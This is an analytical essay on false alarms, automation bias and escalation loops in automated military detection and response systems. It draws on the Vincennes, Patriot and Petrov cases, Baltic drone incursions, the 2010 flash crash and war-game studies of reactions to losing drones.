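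An officer who hears that the sensor is "99 per cent accurate" may assume that an alarm is almost certainly real, when the chance is about one in eleven. The officer would be ignoring the base rate, which is how common hostile objects are.

The same sensor's alarms would be far more reliable in a war. With 100 hostile objects among the 10,000 harmless ones, it would produce 99 real alarms and still 10 false ones, so about 91 per cent would be real. This is another reason to have separate rules for peacetime and wartime, even for the same equipment. In a crisis, nobody knows whether the peacetime or the wartime base rate applies.

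A second sensor of the same quality would greatly reduce false alarms if its errors were independent of the first one's and only alarms raised by both sensors counted. Both would raise a false alarm about the same harmless object only once in a million times, which gives an average of 0.01 joint false alarms among the 10,000 objects. Both would detect the hostile object 98 per cent of the time, so about 99 per cent of joint alarms would be real. The chance of missing an attack would rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

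### When two sensors make the same mistake

Independence between the sensors is hard to achieve, so the next table uses the same numbers as above but assumes that the second sensor repeats some of the first one's false alarms.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms from both | Share of joint alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 0.01 | 99% |
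| 1% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 5 | 16% |
| 100% | 10 | 9% |

If the second sensor repeats only a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms, half of the alarms that both sensors raise are false. If it repeats all of them, its agreement increases confidence in an alarm without making the alarm more likely to be real.

Two sensors can make the same mistake if they share software. Radars from different manufacturers may feed the same classification program, which can mislabel the same balloon twice. Separate programs can also misidentify the same unusual object if their developers trained them on the same recordings and the object was not in those recordings. A single report may also reach a headquarters by two routes and look like two sightings. Engineers can prevent this by labelling each report with its origin, but only if every country in the network does so.

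Deception is worse than accidental error because an opponent chooses when and how to cause it. Russia already flies cheap decoy drones that resemble the Geran-2 on radar, and a decoy with a similar engine could also fool microphones. The false-alarm rate that engineers measured in a quiet trial is therefore a poor guide to the rate during an attack.

Different kinds of sensor are more useful than several of the same kind. A balloon may look like a drone on radar, but it makes no engine noise. The Romanian experiment that merged data from three manufacturers' radars solved a technical problem, but adding a microphone or camera would probably do more to catch a mistake that all the radars make than adding a fourth radar.

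### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

Several people can also make the same mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, according to Time's *Blaming men not machines*. The ship had the Aegis combat system and was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used.

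Aegis tracked the plane accurately, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The system's records showed the plane climbing steadily and sending a type of identification code that civilian aircraft use, but the crew believed it was a descending F-14 fighter about to attack them.

The misidentification began with a badly designed control. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds the area from which his equipment accepted identification signals stayed near the airfield instead of following the plane. He read a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. Investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals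 unusually far.

When the plane was about 15 nautical miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The officer responsible for air defence passed the report to the captain without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later explained that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members also believed the plane was descending, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

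The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had turned down a request to fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. His final decision took less than a minute.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from the ship's combat system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had determined the outcome. The plane had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. He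 argued that even without the F-14 report, the crew would still have labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile" and probably acted the same way.

If Crowe was right, the initial assumption that the aircraft was hostile did more damage than the mistakes. He pointed out that an attacker might fly in an airline corridor or send a civilian code as a disguise. By that reasoning, almost nothing the airliner did could have proved it harmless. A response rule that treats unidentified objects as hostile by default would have the same flaw.

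*The Vicennes incident*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, examines another possible explanation for the altitude error. The crew may have confused the airliner with another aircraft because of a mix-up in the track numbers that computers assigned to the two planes. The error would then be partly due to how the ships' computers labelled aircraft, and not only to the sailors' state of mind.

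The crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked accurate machine data, though people often cite the case as a warning against trusting machines. This doesn't prove that automatic fire would have spared the airliner, because software that combined the stray military code, the plane's course and its silence on the radio could have made the same mistake. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Modern AI can attempt that task, but the case provides no evidence of how well it would do.

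### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

American Patriot crews trusted a machine that was wrong during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery fired at a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crewmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery's display showed a radar-homing missile heading directly at the battery. The battery's equipment sent the aircraft an identification signal and received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and broke no rules.

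FlightGlobal reported that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The battery was also in "autonomous" mode, which here meant that it had no voice or data link to its headquarters, not that it fired without people. FlightGlobal also reported that the battery's newly trained operators had less than a minute to decide whether to fire and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

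The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet, according to a copy of the board's findings posted as *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have allowed it to destroy the radar and kill its operators. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told parliament that no single cause was to blame.

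On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*, according to The Register (2004). In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response even though the Patriot had not fired.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, it found that the systems had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, so there was no second, independent source of information.

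Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the panel largely blamed the difficulty of tracking a single incoming missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. The panel still called the system a "substantial success", according to MIT Technology Review.

For 12 years, the US Army had also trained the officers who controlled Patriot fire to focus on ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking everything else in the sky had declined, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The weakness was known before the war. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and saying it was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it.

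Horowitz treats the shootdowns as an example of automation bias caused by false confidence in the identification equipment. That is fair, but the army had taught its crews to trust the system, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had little information to contradict it. Telling that crew to be more sceptical would not have restored the missing link to headquarters.

Patriot classified objects using criteria that people had set in advance, so the case is weak evidence about machine learning. A modern program might distinguish a jet from a missile more reliably, but its failures might also be harder to predict or explain.

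### Petrov's false warning, 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that American nuclear missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported the alarm to his superiors as a malfunction rather than an attack.

Most of what outsiders know about Petrov's reasoning comes from his later interviews, not from a published official inquiry. He recalled that the system reported five launches and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and he doubted the system, which was still new. Later accounts attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds, which the satellite system misidentified as the flare of rocket engines.

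Petrov was in effect using a base rate. A real attack was very unlikely, and one of that size even less likely, so an error was the better explanation even though the system rated its warning as reliable. Software that examined only the satellite data could not have taken those odds into account.

Horowitz believes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This is possible, but Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and nobody knows how his superiors or the Soviet leadership would have treated his report. Petrov became famous because he was right, so his case doesn't prove that people reliably catch such errors, and the *Vincennes* crew made theirs worse. Oko did not use modern AI, so we can't infer from the case whether today's software would recognise reflected sunlight.

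### Trust that runs ahead of performance, or behind it

Petrov trusted his warning system less than its designers intended, while the Patriot crews trusted theirs too much. Horowitz explains such differences by comparing how well a technology works with how well its users think it works. He divides the relationship between the two into three periods.

Automation bias is most likely when enthusiasm for automation runs ahead of its performance. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Those who had it missed events it did not point out and followed its wrong advice, even against their training and other indicators that were entirely correct. These experiments date from the 1990s and did not involve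 an attack, but they show that a mostly reliable aid can make people less careful.

After disappointments or accidents, people may trust a system less than its performance warrants, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. In his example from the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns although better rifles were available. Officers in an early-warning centre might similarly reject software that could have exposed a false alarm. Experience eventually brings expectations into line with performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

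Horowitz presents this as a conceptual model and says there is little evidence yet from military AI. Some technologies never go through a period of hype, and an accident can push users back into distrust. He also suggests that a small trust gap might help in detecting missile attacks by protecting against automation bias, an idea that fits Petrov's doubts about Oko.

Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn found that greater knowledge and experience of AI reduce automation bias, so training should help. But they also found that people with only a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it. This matters for short courses like the 20-day one in Poland, which may teach people to operate a system without teaching them when it fails.

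Crews will find it harder to calibrate their trust at a contested border than in the model, because the software's performance can change faster than their trust does. A crew may learn over several months that its software is right 98 per cent of the time. If the opponent then introduces a new decoy or starts jamming, accuracy can drop overnight while the crew's confidence still reflects the earlier months. A software update can cause the same mismatch.

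### Stray drones and balloons over the Baltic states

The Baltic states have had many alarms in 2026 that they could have misread. In March, drones came down in all three countries within 48 hours, according to SigmaLive's *Ουκρανικά drones παρεξέκλιναν της πορείας τους και έπεσαν σε Εσθονία-Λετονία*. One fell into a Lithuanian lake, one crashed in Latvia and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, two kilometres from Russia. Officials in all three countries said the drones were Ukrainian and meant for Russian targets. Russian authorities were reporting an attack on two of their Baltic ports at about the time of the Estonian and Latvian crashes.

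On 19 May, a Ukrainian drone entered Estonia from Russia at around noon, and a Romanian F-16 on a training flight shot it down 14 minutes later (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). The Estonian military said that Russia was jamming and spoofing satellite navigation at the time. Ukraine apologised and accused Russia of redirecting its drones. A drone that loses its navigation can drift across a border by accident, so the reported jamming and spoofing do not prove that Russia steered this one into Estonia on purpose.

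Estonia's sensors worked. They tracked the drone from before it crossed the border, and it could have killed someone. Defence Minister Hanno Pevkur said officials decided to bring it down because of its trajectory (Associated Press, *Romanian jet shoots down what’s believed to have been a Ukrainian drone*). An automated system with a rule about trajectories might also have fired, and that would probably have been the right response.

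Unlike the drones that entered Poland in September 2025, this one belonged to a friendly country, although it arrived from Russia. A system that inferred the attacker from the direction of approach would have wrongly reported a Russian attack on a NATO member. The same data could justify destroying the drone but not retaliating against Russia, so a response rule should separate the two decisions.

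Russian officers could mistake a stray drone for one launched from a NATO country. In March a drone entered Latvia from Belarus and then flew on into Russia. Anyone who first detected it as it left Latvia might have concluded that it had taken off there. On the day of the Estonian shootdown, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states, and threatened Latvia with retaliation. Latvia's president said it was a lie that his country allowed such attacks. An officer who believed the intelligence service's claim could take a stray drone as proof.

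Political pressure affects how readily officials issue warnings. In May Latvia's prime minister resigned after a dispute over the handling of stray drones had already forced out the defence minister. Their departures give officials a strong reason to warn too often rather than too rarely. But warnings also disrupt daily life. On 19 May an alert in Latvia stopped trains, closed shops and interrupted national school exams.

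The balloons are closer to a pure base-rate problem. On the November night when jets chased a drone across Lithuania, suspected balloons far outnumbered the four drones that Euronews reported. All three Baltic states told people to take shelter from unidentified drones and later withdrew the alerts, according to Reuters' *Baltic nations briefly issue drone alerts as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). At least one drone was real, so the withdrawn alerts were not necessarily mistakes. But civilians who repeatedly take shelter and see nothing happen may lose trust in the alerts and stop going.

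So far, the Baltic incidents have mainly led to alerts and single shots at uncrewed aircraft. People were involved in the decisions, and the drones were slow enough to give them several minutes to think. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how an automated system would perform under the same confusion during a large attack.

### Fishing boats and maritime militia in the South China Sea

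Better identification would help less in the South China Sea, where China's maritime militia uses boats that look like ordinary fishing vessels. Song-Pehamberger and Klein estimate that the militia can draw on thousands of these boats, and argue that the ambiguity is deliberate. Other countries struggle to prove who is responsible for an aggressive act, and civilian fishing boats have legal protection that warships do not.

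Militia boats undermine the base-rate calculation, which assumes that each object is either harmless or hostile and that somebody can eventually find out which. The same boat may catch fish in the morning and block a Philippine supply boat in the afternoon. Training software to recognise militia boats requires correctly labelled examples, which often nobody outside China can supply. Behaviour is only a partial guide, because ordinary fishing boats also gather in groups, stop suddenly and switch off their tracking signals.

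Even a small error rate matters when a military monitors thousands of vessels. If the sensor from the earlier example had checked the 18,241 vessels that the Philippine military monitored in November 2026, it would have raised about 18 false alarms. A rule based on radio silence would have flagged more than 4,000 vessels.

Failing to answer a radio warning is also poor evidence of hostility. The *Vincennes* investigators concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to listen to the emergency frequency, and that the ship's warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. A fishing crew may have a broken radio, speak another language or not realise that a message is meant for them.

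China's proposed island defence would face the same difficulty. Many fishing boats are low and noisy, like the attack boats that its combined sensors are meant to find. Several sensors could therefore correctly detect the same small boat approaching a reef without showing whether it carried explosives.

Accidents between crewed ships could also mislead software. In August 2025 a Chinese coast guard ship crashed into a Chinese navy ship while chasing a Philippine boat. The crews could see what had happened, but a distant automated system that detected only a damaged Chinese warship near a Philippine vessel might classify the event as an attack.

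Missing a real attack would be just as serious as a false alarm for a country defending an island. In 1974 Chinese fishing vessels seized several islands in the Paracels, and when the South Vietnamese navy tried to drive them away, Chinese warships joined in. Software that dismissed all fishing boats as harmless would have missed the start of that seizure, but if it treated them all as hostile, it would sooner or later attack fishermen.

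## What happens when both sides' systems react to each other

An automated attack on the wrong boat might end with an apology and compensation. It could escalate if the other side also has an automated response system, because each system could then respond to the other's response. This can happen even if neither system malfunctions, because two response rules that are each easy to justify can together lead both sides to use more and more force.

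### How two sensible rules form a loop

Suppose two countries keep attack drones on either side of a border, aimed at each other's launch sites. The first country's rule is to launch 1.2 drones for every enemy launch its radar detects, with the extra 0.2 allowing for drones that fail or miss. The second country's rule is to launch 1.1 for every launch it detects.

After a false alarm, the second country launches 10 drones. The first responds with 12, and the second responds to those with about 13. One full exchange has multiplied the second country's launches by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32, and every later exchange does the same:

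launches after n exchanges = first launch × 1.32ⁿ

After ten exchanges, the second country would be launching about 160 drones at once, about 16 times the first launch. At 30 seconds an exchange, that would take five minutes.

If officers on both sides took half an hour over each exchange but kept to the same rules, they would reach the same number of drones in five hours. The response factors determine whether the loop grows, but at a slower pace someone may have time to notice and change them.

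The loop dies out if the product of the two factors is below one. The table compares the size of later launches with that of the first.

| First country's factor | Second country's factor | Product | After 5 exchanges | After 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.32 | 4.0 times | 16 times |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.82 times | 0.66 times |
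| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 times | 0.006 times |

One country can therefore end the loop alone, but only if its own factor is low enough to offset the other's. If its rival responds at 1.2, its own factor has to stay below about 0.83. Neither country can calculate this with much confidence, because armed forces keep their response rules secret.

A country can also be wrong about its own factor. Suppose both sides intend to match each other exactly, but decoys and false echoes make each count 10 per cent too many drones. Each would then respond at a factor of 1.1, and launches would grow almost sevenfold in ten exchanges. This escalation would be inadvertent, because officers on each side would believe that they had only matched the other.

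### The $23.7 million book

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, reports that two booksellers on Amazon created such a loop by accident in 2011. A researcher in his laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at about $35, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost more than $1.7 million.

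Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules from their prices. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the second seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not have the book and needed the margin to buy a copy if someone ordered it.

The product of the two factors is about 1.27, enough to raise the price almost elevenfold in ten days. The price peaked on 18 April at the figure in Eisen's title. The next day, after someone had noticed, the first seller's price fell to $106.23, and the second seller's then fell to $134.97 in response.

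This kind of growth is hardest to recognise early on, when stopping it would be easiest. If the loop had begun at $134.97, the price would have taken about 51 days to reach its peak. It would have stayed below $1,000 for the first week, which is high for a book but not obviously absurd.

The first seller always undercut its rival, but the price still rose because the second seller's factor more than offset the discount. The first seller could end the loop at no cost by resetting one price. A country in the border example could also end its part in the loop if it stopped launching, but it would have to stop while the other side's drones were still on their way.

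### Scharre's argument for a "flash war"

Paul Scharre fears a "flash war", in which opposing military systems, by reacting to each other, could escalate a conflict faster than people could control it. Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he notes that existing air and missile defences already have automatic modes. He expects this small area of machine control to grow until thousands of drones on each side react to one another along an entire front. People might then be like a coach on the sidelines, able to change the general guidance but not to intervene in any particular action.

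Armed forces might prefer not to hand decisions to machines, and Scharre thinks most American officers would. But a rival that does so puts pressure on everyone else to follow, because its machines decide faster, even if they decide badly. Scharre cites Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose "Terminators" made worse decisions more quickly.

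Testing would not remove the danger, because an armed force can test its own system thoroughly and still not know how it will interact with the enemy's. AI Frontiers argues that no country will reveal what its military AI can do, so opposing systems will probably interact for the first time in a real confrontation.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes an extreme case among its invented scenarios, in which leaders write "red lines" into the software of their drone fleets to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers a reply that crosses a deeper red line, and the fighting eventually kills almost everyone. The scenario is not evidence that this would happen, but it does include a realistic political obstacle, since leaders who want to relax the rules during a crisis are afraid of looking weak.

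Scharre thinks warfare at the speed and scale of a "flash war" may be several decades away. His main evidence that it could happen comes from the stock market.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the regulators of American futures and stock markets.

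The May 6 flash crash began in the market for E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

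High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began to sell them too. With few other buyers, they passed the same contracts rapidly among themselves. Mother Jones (2010) reported that the regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

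All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency firms then triple the volume by trading with one another, the program sells 2,700, although nobody new wants to buy. The rule's designers had treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. The regulators' staff concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of this in a volatile market, according to the extract published by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010).

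An automated response rule may use the number of enemy drones in the air to measure how determined the enemy is. This can be a poor measure, because the enemy may have launched those drones in reaction to the system's own launches.

E-Mini prices fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that the added buying led to a recovery. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. The pause therefore broke the loop without stopping the program that did most to start it.

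Individual shares fared worse than futures, which had been helped by a single pause that applied to everybody. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, set off by different signals, and when many firms withdrew at once, almost nobody was left to trade with. Some shares changed hands for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices far from what the shares had been worth moments earlier.

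The fall was not large enough to trigger the market-wide "circuit breakers", and regulators' staff quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report* said that none had operated that day. In June 2010 the SEC approved a new kind of halt for single stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that every US exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Trading across the whole market also halts when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close, and the futures market stops at the same time, according to CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits*.

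FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second trading pause had worked well but could be too short if important news broke while prices were falling.

Experts still disagree about how much each participant contributed to the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause it but made it worse by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. In the published version, they found that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Trading that seemed harmless on ordinary days added to the damage when one seller was unusually large.

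Other suspects include Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to "spoofing" (placing orders he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders). WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) observed that almost six years after the crash, nobody knew exactly what had happened. Investigators had detailed records of the trades, and no enemy was trying to hide them. After a sudden exchange of fire, a government might have only hours to work out who started it, using incomplete records from one side.

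### How far the comparison with war holds

Traders can pass the same contract back and forth indefinitely, whereas a country can use an attack drone only once. If the first country in the border example had 200 drones ready, it would run out during the seventh exchange, a little over three minutes after the first launch. This limits a flash war, but the two sides could still launch nearly 400 drones in that time, and a commander with no drones left may turn to missiles or crewed aircraft. The shortage of drones that worries EFDI's planners would also limit a loop, and larger stocks would let it run longer.

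Weapons also take time to travel. The 30-second exchange is possible only because both sides' systems are set to respond when radar detects a launch. If each side waited until the other's drones had crossed 10 kilometres at 50 metres per second, a full exchange would take nearly seven minutes, and ten exchanges would take more than an hour. The choice of trigger can therefore matter more than the speed of the computer. But if a side waits, the first drones may destroy the launchers it needs to respond.

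Jamming most resembles stock trading, since it takes effect at once and uses no ammunition. Two automated jammers could repeatedly increase their power or widen their range of frequencies in response to each other, all within seconds. This would probably kill nobody directly, but it could cut officers off from their weapons just when they needed to intervene.

The border example also assumes that each side responds with the same kind of weapon. A country could send up interceptors that destroy incoming drones but cannot reach its neighbour. If the neighbour's software ignored them, no loop would form. Close-in guns on ships work similarly, which helps explain why navies have operated them for decades without a flash war. A common launcher for attack and defence, which Donahue wanted for EFDI, would weaken this protection. Responding with a different kind of weapon can also be more dangerous,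 since one missile fired at a headquarters could be more provocative than a dozen drones fired at empty launch pads.

The biggest difference is that no shared authority can stop a war. The Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds without needing its traders' consent, and no trader could gain by ignoring the order. Scharre says war has no comparable way to call a timeout. Governments could arrange pauses in advance, but each would have to trust the other to observe them. A pause may also do less good than it did in Chicago, where low prices attracted buyers as soon as trading resumed. Nothing in a war restores stability as reliably, and nobody can reverse deaths the way the exchanges cancelled trades.

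Nobody has yet reported a flash war, even in Ukraine, where both sides use huge numbers of drones. Scharre notes that people still control most of those drones remotely. The lack of a flash war there is only mildly reassuring, because it is weak evidence of what would happen if both sides automated their responses.

The 2010 crash is good evidence that programs can interact in ways their owners did not foresee, but much weaker evidence that a large war would break out within minutes, since weapon stocks and flight times would slow most exchanges between military systems. A short, violent exchange that leaves leaders to decide what to do next is more likely. Many of the losses could be machines, so what follows would depend heavily on how people react to losing them.

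### Three incidents involving drones

Uncrewed systems may make a clash more likely to start but less likely to escalate. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Once a clash has begun, however, a government that loses a drone has no crew deaths to avenge, so it may face less pressure to retaliate.

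On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay, as the crew of the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, were about to recover it. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese crew ignored them. The Pentagon said the drone was collecting unclassified data such as water temperature and saltiness. China said it had picked up an unknown object to protect shipping. Because the drone was uncrewed, the seizure did not leave China holding American sailors. The United States protested, and China returned the drone five days later.

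Iran's downing of an American drone on 20 June 2019 came much closer to causing a war. The drone, a large US Navy Global Hawk surveillance aircraft worth about $130 million, was shot down near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Donald Trump said he stopped a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him that about 150 people might die. He called that disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

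An Iranian general said that Iran had chosen not to attack an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people aboard. If that is true, whether an aircraft had a crew mattered to commanders on both sides. The World (2022) likewise attributes the avoidance of a wider war to the Global Hawk being a drone. That explanation is convincing but slightly too reassuring, because the American strike was nearly under way when Trump reconsidered.

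In September 2025, Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down up to four of the Russian drones that had entered Poland. It was the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Many of the drones were cheap decoys, and nobody died. Russia denied that it had meant to attack Poland. The allies sent more aircraft and air defences to the eastern flank in an operation called Eastern Sentry, but did not strike Russian launch sites, and Russia did not retaliate for the lost drones.

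These incidents fit the idea that losing machines causes less anger than losing people, but they can't prove it, because governments had other reasons for restraint, including the fear of fighting a nuclear power. *Wargame of Drones*, by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), points to a closer comparison from 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the two aircraft and their missions also differed in ways other than whether a pilot was aboard.

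### Lin-Greenberg's war games

Lin-Greenberg designed a war game to vary only whether a crew was present. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries.

In the scenario, Katunia used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. The wreckage fell inside Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aeroplane, and that all four people aboard had died.

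| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | None | All three |
| Sent a force into Katunia to recover remains or wreckage | None, though one would do so "if easy" | Two |
| Main alternatives to strikes | Diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, shows of force | Considered but judged too weak |

The players' discussions help explain the difference. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer who had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But most of the discussion was about how to prevent further attacks without starting a larger war, and the players thought a drone was worth less risk than a crew. These considerations influenced both choices more than emotion did.

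The teams that lost a drone were more worried than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would look weak and invite attacks on crewed aircraft. One team wanted fighter jets to escort future drone flights and threatened military retaliation if Katunia attacked again. An escort might deter Katunia, but it would also put pilots within range of its missiles.

With so few teams, chance could have affected the result. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group about once in 35 tries. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even one whose pilot had been rescued.

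That last result suggests that officers see an attack on a crewed aircraft as a different kind of act, whether or not anybody dies. But all the participants had American military backgrounds, and Russian or Chinese officers might judge differently. Nobody played Katunia either, so the games measured how the teams responded but not how they would have reacted to a reply.

Restraint after a shootdown can encourage more shootdowns. In a separate war game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack a rival's drones if they expected little retaliation. Attacks may therefore become much more common in seas or along borders with many uncrewed systems, though each would be less likely to start a war than an attack on a crewed vessel. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger, which his study does not establish.

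### Why human restraint may not carry over to automated replies

In all these cases, people learned what had happened and then decided what to do. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to decide, in which time the systems in the border example could have completed 60 exchanges. Trump had already approved the strike on Iran when he asked how many people it would kill. An automated rule triggered by the loss of an American aircraft would have responded before he could ask, unless its designers had included a check on expected deaths.

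Automated systems could be programmed with some of the restraint that people show. A country always knows whether its own lost aircraft had a crew, so it could easily instruct its software to report the loss of a drone without firing back. Automated restraint could be more dependable than human restraint in this respect, because software feels no anger and would follow the instruction even if an officer wanted revenge.

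The target of a reply may have a crew even if the lost machine did not. Suppose a system responds to the loss of a drone by destroying the launcher that shot it down, and three soldiers die. Officers on the other side are now in the same position as Lin-Greenberg's crewed-aircraft teams, all of which wanted strikes. Software may not be able to tell in advance whether a target has a crew, especially if it is an "optionally manned" vehicle, which Donahue requested for EFDI and an opponent could also build.

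Lin-Greenberg expects stronger retaliation if repeated drone losses make it hard for a country to carry out its operations, particularly if it has few drones to begin with. The Philippine Navy, for example, has four Tritons. One player described the Predator as "a mostly disposable asset", but the uncrewed zone planned for the eastern flank would be the front line of the defence. A loop between two automated systems could destroy several sensors very quickly, and planners would have good reason to treat such a sudden loss as the beginning of an attack.

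Governments may also find it harder to overlook the loss of a drone. Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders can deny or ignore the destruction of a drone because there are no prisoners or funerals. But if NATO's border sensors send data to all the allies, officials in many countries would know of the loss within minutes, and some might press for a response.

Commanders can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and soldiers will understand roughly what that means even if nobody can define it. Scharre's deepest doubt is whether AI, given the same order, would judge the consequences as soldiers do. He thinks more autonomy during the Cuban Missile Crisis would have made it easier for events to get out of control.

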